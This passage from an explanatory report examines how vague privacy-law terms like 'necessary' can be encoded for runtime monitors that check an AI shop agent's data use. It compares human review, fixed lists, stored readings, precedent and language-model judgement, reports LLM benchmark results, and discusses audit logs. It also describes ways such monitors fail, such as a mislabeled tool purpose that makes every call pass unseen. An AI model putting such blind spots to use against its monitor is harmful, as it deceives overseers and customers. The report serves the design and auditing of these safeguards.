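The first condition is easy, because recital 47 names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The rest of the case could raise four kinds of doubt:

| Kind of doubt | In Ann's case | What would settle it |
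|---|---|---|
| Open texture | Are six years of purchases "necessary" to check one order? | A judgement about this use |
| Ambiguity | The store's privacy notice mentions "payments and orders from the last year". Does "from the last year" apply to payments too? | Choosing one reading, which then holds for every customer |
| Missing fact | Did the order come from Ann's usual phone? | Looking it up |
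| Balancing | Does preventing a €900 loss outweigh Ann's interest in keeping her purchases private? | Weighing two interests that both count |

Heydari and Leowald take the contrast behind the last row, between subsumption and balancing, from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In subsumption, one deduces a conclusion from a rule and a description of the facts. Balancing requires a judgement of how seriously each side's interests are affected, which no earlier premise supplies.

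An encoding can get a verdict in Ann's case in five ways:

| Treatment | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the predicate to a person | A reviewer | During or after each case |
| Fix a list | The company that deploys the agent | Before the agent starts |
| Store rival readings | The encoders collect them, and a user picks one | Before each run |
| Follow precedent | Courts | After earlier disputes |
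| Ask a language model | The model | During each case |

### Leaving the question to a person

PrivacyLFP represents such terms as uninterpreted predicates. In Ann's case, `reduce` would return `necessary` and `overridden` as open questions. This preserves the law's vague wording, and the reviewer can consider details that the people who encoded the law did not foresee.

If the agent checks 2,000 orders a day and each review takes three minutes, the store needs 100 hours of review a day. It also needs each answer before the phone leaves the warehouse. Two reviewers may also disagree, and the formula doesn't determine which of them is right.

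A program can at least narrow the question. *Know Your Limits* (2026) proposes, as future work, that a solver look for minimal correction subsets, which are sets of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no statement removed unnecessarily. If a lawyer expects the fraud check to be lawful but the program returns the opposite result, the solver might trace the conflict to the single statement that the purchase history is unnecessary. The lawyer would then only have to decide whether that statement is right.

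Heydari and Leowald also propose that their kernel check the structure of a reviewer's argument. It could reject an assessment if the reviewer went from "fraud prevention is legitimate" to "permitted" without considering necessity or Ann's interests. But it would accept an assessment if the reviewer considered her interests and gave them no weight.

### Fixing a list in advance

C-Trace replaces both judgements with lists. The store would list fraud prevention as a declared purpose and as a purpose exempt from consent, and list purchase history as data that fraud prevention needs. After that, the agent could read any customer's history for a fraud check, and the monitor would approve each call immediately. Anyone can inspect the lists, and every customer gets the same treatment.

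That sameness is also the problem, because the store has decided what is necessary, and how to balance the interests, before it knows anything about the order or the customer. The list allows the agent to read six years of purchases to check a €10 order. It also applies to children, whose interests Article 6(1)(f) specifically mentions, and to customers who have objected under Article 21.

A list of exceptions can also go beyond what the law allows. Kahani and colleagues suggest that a deployer could add fraud prevention to the erasure rule as one of the exceptions in Article 17(3), but that paragraph does not mention it. The paragraph's exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims would cover some fraud checks, but a general exemption for fraud prevention would let the agent keep disclosing data that the store should have erased.

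HIPAA combines a list with individual review. For routine disclosures, a hospital sets standard protocols that limit what staff may send. For other disclosures, it must develop criteria and review each request. The store could similarly let the agent see the last ten delivery addresses for any order above €500 and have a person review requests for anything more.

### Storing rival readings

DAPRECO can record several interpretations of the same provision. In Ann's case, a strict interpretation might be that using her history is necessary only if no less intrusive check would work. A looser one might be that using it is necessary if it makes the check considerably more reliable. If texting a code to Ann's phone would work about as well, the strict interpretation forbids the agent to read her history, but the looser one might still allow it.

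Somebody then has to choose a reading, or the program could run both, act when they give the same result, and refer the other cases to a person. This works for a few disputed terms, but ten terms with two readings each give 1,024 combinations.

Encoding rival readings works better for ambiguity than for open texture. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* mentions a 2026 study by Coppola of competing readings of Italy's electoral law. Each reading gives a definite result when applied to the 2022 election data. The results differ in which deputies are elected, and one matches the official outcome. But both readings of "necessary" contain further vague terms, such as "less intrusive" and "considerably", so someone still has to apply those terms for the program.

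A stored reading may also be a mistake that the encoding presents as a legal opinion. Vernie and Grabmair describe a case in which models disagreed about a gym's contract. Under EU law, a term that the gym drafted in advance counts as not individually negotiated, and a gym that claims it did negotiate a term has to prove it. To treat a term as not individually negotiated, Kimi K2.5 required both that the gym had drafted it in advance and that the gym had failed to prove negotiation, while two other models accepted either. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's version wrong because the rule on proof is a procedural protection for the customer and does not add a condition.

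### Letting precedent settle the case

Heydari and Leowald describe a theory by the philosopher John Horty that does without a fixed core of meaning. In this theory, each court decision ranks the reasons on one side above the reasons on the other. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle for the purposes of the park rule, because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians. The court ranked that reason above the fact that people ride mopeds for recreation. Later courts then face these constraints:

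| New object | Reasons present | What the court may do |
|---|---|---|
| Motorized scooter | The same dangerous speed | It must call the scooter a vehicle |
| Child's tricycle | Recreation, at low speed | It must not call the tricycle a vehicle |
| Ambulance | An emergency function that no court has weighed | It may decide either way |

Whatever the court decides about the ambulance adds to the ranking, so over time fewer cases remain open.

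Suppose a court has allowed a store to check orders against customers' past purchases because protecting customers from stolen accounts outweighed the intrusion into their private habits. If Ann's case involves only those two reasons, the ranking requires the same result. But if her history includes medicines, that is a new reason against using it, and the earlier decision doesn't settle her case.

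A program could compute which outcomes are consistent with the ranking, but somebody first has to list the reasons in each case, and those reasons can be vague too. For example, whether an electric bicycle can reach speeds "dangerous to pedestrians" is about as uncertain as whether it is a vehicle. Heydari and Leowald use Horty's theory to argue that formalizing law is realistic, but they build their own system on rules instead of ranked reasons.

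### Asking a language model

A model can read the whole description of a case and apply a vague term to it without being given a definition. In GoldCoin, an early attempt from 2024, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4 write several stories for each of the 309 HIPAA clauses that it had labelled as permitting or forbidding a disclosure, then filtered the stories and kept one per clause. They trained four small models on these stories and tested them on 107 real HIPAA cases. Llama 2 13B, the best of the four at finding the relevant law, gave the right verdict in 82 cases but cited the right clause in only 57, so at least 25 of its correct verdicts came with the wrong clause. Because each training story was based on a single clause, the models also had little practice with exceptions in other parts of the regulation.

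A year later, *Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gave models the relevant law with each question. The researchers used GPT-4 to help arrange HIPAA as a tree of 231 permissions and 32 prohibitions. Two of the researchers and a law student checked the tree. The team also built a graph of 296 roles, so that a program could work out, for example, that a surgeon is a "covered entity". For each case, the program retrieved clauses that seemed relevant, and a model reasoned from them.

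Li and colleagues tested this on the same 107 cases and 107 others to which HIPAA did not apply. With the best retrieval method, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. The results for Llama 3 8B show where the help went:

| Real HIPAA cases | Right without the clauses | Right with the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted (87) | 64 | 74 |
| Prohibited (20) | 11 | 9 |

The drop from 11 to 9 could be chance, but the researchers found a likely cause when they read GPT-4's errors on prohibited cases. When a clause required a condition that the case did not mention, models tended to assume the condition was met. In Ann's case, a model might read that fraud checks are lawful if "strictly necessary" and assume that this check is. A program that always answered "permit" would have been right in 87 of the 107 cases, more than any of the four GoldCoin models, but it would have missed every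 violation.

*ContextLens*, from 2026, tries to stop models from assuming such conditions by letting them answer "not sure" about each GDPR provision. If the model can't confirm any ground for processing, the method's fixed rules return "prohibited". Li and colleagues say a human should then audit the verdict. For Ann, the model might answer "no" on consent and "not sure" on legitimate interests, so the agent would have to wait for a person to review the case.

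The method helped with the AI Act but often hurt with the GDPR. These are accuracy scores in percent for four of the models:

| Model | GDPR, one direct question | GDPR, ContextLens | AI Act, one direct question | AI Act, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 91.9 | 71.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 74.8 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 89.2 |

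ContextLens's gains on the AI Act probably overstate its benefit. It takes its questions about the Act from an online compliance checker. The benchmark's creators apparently used the same questionnaire to compute the correct answers, so ContextLens follows the decision tree that produced the labels.

Some of the GDPR losses may also come from doubtful labels in the benchmark. In one case, Microsoft updates its privacy policy and informs its users, which the benchmark labels as permitted. Gemini found no consent and could not determine whether a contract made the processing necessary, so the rules returned "prohibited". Li and colleagues think this verdict may well be correct. But the 31 cases where the model found no clear basis for either verdict explain only part of the loss, since leaving them all out raises Gemini's score only from 83.1% to 85.1%.

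An answer of "not sure" can mean that a fact is missing or that a legal term is vague, and the output doesn't show which. Someone can check the store's records to find out whether Ann consented, but more records may not settle whether her purchase history is necessary, because "necessary" is vague.

Which questions reach a person also depends on the model. On the GDPR cases, GPT-4o-mini marked an average of 5.2 factors as unknown and Gemini marked 7.5. Two graduate students with legal training reviewed 30 cases per model and agreed with every model's choices. Yet agreement among three models was weak, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students judged whether the factors a model had listed were plausible, and several different lists can be plausible without any of them being complete.

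Even the same model can give different answers on different runs. Over three runs with different random seeds, GPT-4o's accuracy on the GDPR cases had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, or about 16 of the 628 cases. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer factual mistakes. But if lawyers would disagree about Ann's case because the law is unsettled, a better model can't determine the right answer.

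### Careful encoders disagree

People who write the rules by hand face the same problem. Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained coders to encode the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act independently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) summarises the first round:

| Agreement between coders | Terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0–10% | 0% |
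| Same meaning | About 50% | 3% |

Different names for the same idea explain the low rate of exact matches, but not why only 3% of the rules had the same meaning. In the second round, the coders agreed on a shared set of terms before working alone again, and the average similarity of their encodings rose from about 4% to 58%. Some of that rise may come from the material, because the second round used different sections of the Act. Three coders are also a small sample, and they still interpreted some points differently.

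Adding a lawyer to the team may not be enough to prevent errors. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, containing both precise and vague provisions, into an advice tool. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law seem stricter than it was, and the participants did not notice these errors. Many of the differences between such tools are therefore mistakes, which a company should correct rather than store as rival readings.

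Lawyers could review the finished rules, but they are unlikely to know the formal language, as Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos point out. The three researchers therefore call for a validation method that both lawyers and specialists in the formal language can use.

C-Trace provides some evidence of which GDPR principles cause the most disagreement. The language model that checked its test results against the text of the GDPR agreed with the test program on 88% of the violations overall, but less often on consent:

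| Principle | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Erasure | 100% |
| Data minimisation | 99% |
| Purpose limitation | 91% |
| Consent | 71% |

Kahani and colleagues describe their formulas as one reasonable reading of the GDPR. One small model's opinion is weak evidence of how often lawyers would disagree, but a lawyer could use it to decide which formula to check first.

### Does vagueness defeat formal verification?

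*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* argues that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, because code removes the flexibility that legal language relies on. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* adds that nobody can break open-textured terms down into well-defined factors. On this view, proofs help least with the questions people are most likely to dispute. For example, the kernel can prove that the agent may read Ann's history if this is necessary and her interests do not override the store's, but Ann and the store disagree about whether those conditions are met. An exact test, such as "no more than one year of purchases", would allow a full proof but would create a specification gap.

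This argument is strong for borderline cases but much weaker for clear cases or provisions with no vague terms. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that words like "reasonable" are deliberately hard to formalize, yet lists data protection, along with tax, as an area suited to code. Classifying whole areas of law this way is too coarse. The GDPR contains both a 72-hour deadline and the phrase "legitimate interests", so an encoder has to decide clause by clause what to formalize.

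Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent keeps narrowing the penumbra, the range of cases where it is unclear whether a term applies. This requires courts to decide cases and publish their reasons. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* notes that only courts can interpret a provision authoritatively, and only if it comes up in a lawsuit.

American health privacy law meets these conditions poorly. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue over a violation, though they can complain to HHS. HHS often closes a case after giving advice or obtaining a voluntary correction, and it settles many of the more serious ones. A settlement may state what a hospital will pay and change, but it doesn't rank the reasons on each side. Fan and colleagues found few public court cases. Their test set has 107 cases, which is little more than one for each of PrivacyLFP's 84 HIPAA clauses, even if the cases were evenly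 spread.

Europe has more material because data protection authorities publish many of their decisions, but the published cases are lopsided. For example, all the GDPR enforcement cases in the benchmark behind *Context Reasoner* involve prohibited conduct. In Horty's terms, decisions against companies can show when a court must forbid a use of data, but rarely when it must allow one, which is what the store needs to know about its fraud check.

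Precedent can also create new uncertainty. After the SRB judgment, a program that checks whether pseudonymised data are personal has to determine whether a particular recipient can identify the people concerned, which may require judgement. Cases involving AI agents could also raise considerations that no court has weighed. An agent might read six years of Ann's purchases in a second and show them to nobody, and a court could see that as better or worse for her privacy than a clerk reading a few pages.

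In privacy law, regulators may narrow vague terms more than courts do. GLBA's regulations require a bank to give customers a "reasonable opportunity" to object before it shares their data, and cite 30 days after mailing the notice as an example of enough time. PrivacyLFP encodes only the statute, so it leaves that waiting period open. A program could accept 30 days or more automatically and refer any shorter wait to a person.

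## What an auditor can and cannot check

However an encoding treats a vague term, an auditor may later have to decide whether to trust the resulting verdict, perhaps after a customer complains or a regulator asks. This involves four separate questions, and formal rules help much more with some than with others:

| Question | What the auditor needs | What a formal rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule match the statute? | The rule, the legal text and court decisions | One fixed text that a lawyer can compare with the law, once for all cases |
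| Are the facts right? | The original messages and records from outside the log | A list of the facts the verdict depended on, but no evidence that they are true |
| Did the program apply the rule correctly? | The rule and the recorded facts | A recomputation that settles the question |
| Is the record complete? | An independent record, such as the mail server's list of sent emails | Almost nothing |

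A language model can also explain its verdict, but even if the explanation is right, an auditor can't recompute the verdict from it, because no fixed procedure leads from one to the other. The *Context Reasoner* model, for example, correctly answered "prohibited" in a case where its reasoning misread Article 26. An explanation also covers only one case, whereas a lawyer who approves a formula approves it for every later case.

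The advantage is smaller for the facts, and may even be reversed. The label `marketing` alone doesn't show an auditor why a message was classified that way, but a model can also quote the sentence that led it to choose the label.

### The record of one blocked email

Take the shop agent's marketing email, which C-Trace blocked because the trace contained no consent. According to Kahani and colleagues, C-Trace then adds a verdict record with four fields to its log: the consent formula, event 9, the category "email" and the decision "block". The log stores this beside the event itself. An engineer could find the call from these fields, but an auditor needs more. For an email to Ann, a fuller record might be:

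```
event:     9, send_marketing_email to ann@example.com, 14:02:10
data:      email            source: category extractor, version 5
purpose:   marketing        source: tool table, version 3
consent:   none found       source: events 1 to 8
rule:      consent formula, version 2
law:       GDPR, Articles 6(1)(a) and 7
verdict:   blocked
human:     no review
```

Suppose Ann complains that she did tick the consent box on the shop's website. The auditor first reruns version 2 of the formula on the recorded facts. It returns "blocked" again, so the program applied the rule correctly. The formula requires consent for marketing, which is a fair reading of the two articles for a shop that relies on consent. The recorded email address and purpose are also correct. However, the website's database contains Ann's consent from the previous day, which nobody had copied into the trace. The error is in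 the record, so the rule needs no change.

If the log had contained only the sentence "I did not send the email because the customer had not consented", the auditor would have had to check the rule, the facts and the model's reasoning, because the sentence would be the same whichever was at fault.

C-Trace keeps two versions of the trace. The accepted trace, which the agent and later checks use, leaves out blocked events. The audit trace keeps every event with its verdict. An auditor needs the audit trace because the accepted trace would show no violations of C-Trace's rules, however often the agent had attempted them.

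Permitted calls are harder to audit than blocked ones. C-Trace identifies the events that made a formula fail, such as an erasure request and the later message that disclosed the person's address, but returns only "compliant" when a formula holds. To check a permitted marketing email, the auditor has to search the log for the consent that justified it. If the program also recorded the number of the consent event, the auditor could quickly see that the consent was Ben's and not Ann's.

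The last field matters when a person overrides the program. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends keeping evidence of who the reviewer was, what authority they had, what triggered their intervention and what happened next. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many serious failures, which come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. For instance, a log might show that a supervisor approved an email, but not that they saw only a one-line summary.

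### A perfect record of a wrong label

Suppose the shop gives its agent a new tool, `send_to_partner`. The partner is an advertising network, but the developer thinks it is a courier and enters the tool's purpose as "support", which needs no consent. Every call then gets the wrong label before C-Trace checks it, so an auditor who reruns the formula will get "permitted" every time. The records contain the right event, rule, version and citation, and no entry is missing.

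Protecting the log from tampering would not help, because the label was wrong from the start. An unalterable log can prove that nobody changed a label after it was recorded. *A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) describes medical agents with audit trails of this kind. The paper tests the whole system in 107,800 runs, measuring how much health information the system exposed and how useful it remained.

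The auditor has to check evidence beyond the verdict, such as the shop's contract with the partner. Keivan Navaie, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends that an agent's trace also include its plan and where it sent the data. Here, the network's address in the log might have raised suspicion. The source field also helps, because the label came from the tool table and checking one line of that table is enough to correct thousands of records.

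Labels from a category extractor take more work to check, because each message can contain a different mistake. The auditor can label a random sample by hand and compare the results with the extractor's labels. If 300 randomly chosen calls contain no wrong label, the error rate is probably below 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). The sample must include calls in which the extractor found no personal data, because the record doesn't show what the extractor missed.

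### Identical verdicts from three programs

C-Trace's Python program gave the same verdicts as MonPoly on all 400 traces compared, and as the Rego version on all 720. If these traces were a random sample, the true rate of disagreement would, by the same approximation, be below 0.75% for MonPoly and below about 0.4% for Rego. These bounds apply only to dialogues of the same kind, and they concern programming errors, not legal ones.

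One team wrote all three programs from the same formulas, so their agreement shows only that the team implemented one reading of the law consistently. To test the reading itself, several people would have to encode the articles independently and compare the results, as Vernie and Grabmair did with drafts from nine models.

Auditors can run the Rego version on a stored trace with standard software, without having to trust the company's own monitor. However, the trace already contains the purposes and data categories that C-Trace assigned, so rerunning the rules repeats any mistake in those labels.

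### What the law requires companies to record

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, Article 5(2), a controller is responsible for following the data protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. The article does not prescribe a log or its contents.

HIPAA is more specific about logs. Under the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, covered entities must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs. HHS now expects to finish an overhaul of these security rules in July 2027 instead of May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

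The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, they must also record who verified the results. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and so must deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*).

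These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to the following dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The shop's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk, so the AI Act would not require it to keep these logs.

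None of these provisions mentions formal rules or gives their verdicts special weight as evidence. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a company that follows the AI Act's official technical standards, once the EU has published them, will be presumed to meet the duties they cover. This presumption could extend to the use of a formal checker if a standard included one. The GDPR also lets companies use approved codes of conduct and certification as part of their evidence of compliance.

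Without such recognition, a regulator or court would have to decide how much weight to give a formal verdict. It could reasonably treat the log as evidence of what the agent did and of the company's efforts to comply, but it would still have to decide for itself whether the formula matched the law. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, quotes the British legal scholar Francis Bennion's view that only a court can authoritatively declare what a statute means. If a court held that the consent formula was wrong because it ignored withdrawals, the log could also be used against the shop, since it would help identify the unlawful emails.

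### Is encoded law harder to contest?

Some legal scholars object to encoding law even when the facts are right and the program works. Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that people can challenge a legal decision because legal language allows more than one interpretation. Each side can argue for its own reading, and an independent court chooses one and gives reasons. A programmer has to choose a reading before the case arises, and the program then applies it automatically. Hildebrandt calls this freezing the future, because the code cannot adapt to circumstances its programmers did not foresee.

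She also distinguishes explaining the software from justifying the decision. "The consent formula failed at event 9" explains why C-Trace blocked Ann's email. Justifying the block would require an argument that the GDPR forbids the email in Ann's circumstances.

Diver adds that the people who write the code also decide when a human can intervene. He cites a report by the Child Poverty Action Group on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit run largely through software. The software's interpretation differed from the legislation in places, and its design prevented staff from making fair exceptions, such as letting someone submit a claim early. According to the report, better design could have avoided some of these problems.

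Explicit rules arguably make an interpretation easier to challenge, because anyone who can read a rule can dispute it. Diver cites Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, who recommend treating encoded rules as interpretations of the law, not translations of it. Arfelt's team and Robol's team both published their rules on withdrawn consent, so a lawyer can see exactly where they differ. A language model may also apply a particular reading of the law consistently, but nobody can look that reading up.

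This reply is convincing for auditors, regulators and researchers, but less so for Ann, who never sees the formula and may not know that a program made the decision. Even people who can see a rule may misjudge it. Diver warns that code written to resemble ordinary language can lead readers to mistake it for the law itself. That risk applies to formats such as Pythen, whose readable condition names can make a missing exception easy to overlook.

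Hildebrandt is mainly concerned with governments and self-executing contracts, and a shop's monitor doesn't stop a court from reaching a different conclusion. But a court may act too late. If a hospital's agent wrongly refuses to send Ann's records to an emergency doctor, a ruling a year later will not help her treatment.

Hildebrandt wants people affected by automated decisions to have at least an effective right of appeal, a meaningful explanation and a legal justification, all enforceable by an independent court. A company could provide part of this by telling people when a program has refused a request and giving them quick access to someone who can overrule it. If the log also recorded the reasons for each reversal, the company could see which rules needed correcting.

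### The log is personal data too

A log detailed enough for an audit contains information about the people whose data the agent used. In 2014 an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he doubted that this was lawful, and in 2018, after the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank refused to name the employees.

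In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the GDPR's right of access covers logs of who has accessed someone's records. Bird & Bird's *CJEU subject access case* reports that the Court treated this log data as personal data. Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice on the right of access for data subjects* explains that the customer in the case had a right to the dates and purposes of the searches, but no general right to the names of the employees who made them. The ruling changed practice in Denmark, where the regulator had regarded logs as outside the right of access, according to Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files*.

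Ann could therefore ask the shop when its agent used her data and for what purposes. If the answer listed a "support" use on a day she had not contacted the shop, she would have reason to question the label. She might notice the mistake with `send_to_partner` before any auditor did.

Keeping the log creates a further problem when Ann asks the shop to erase her data. C-Trace records the request with an identifier, such as her email address, and its log is append-only, so new entries never replace old ones. Deleting the entry would remove evidence that the shop honoured her request, but keeping it would preserve some of the data she wanted erased. The shop could replace her address with a code, but the code would still be personal data for the shop if the shop could link it back to her. The GDPR allows companies to keep data they need for a legal obligation or claim, so the shop would have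 to decide which parts of the entry it needs and for how long.
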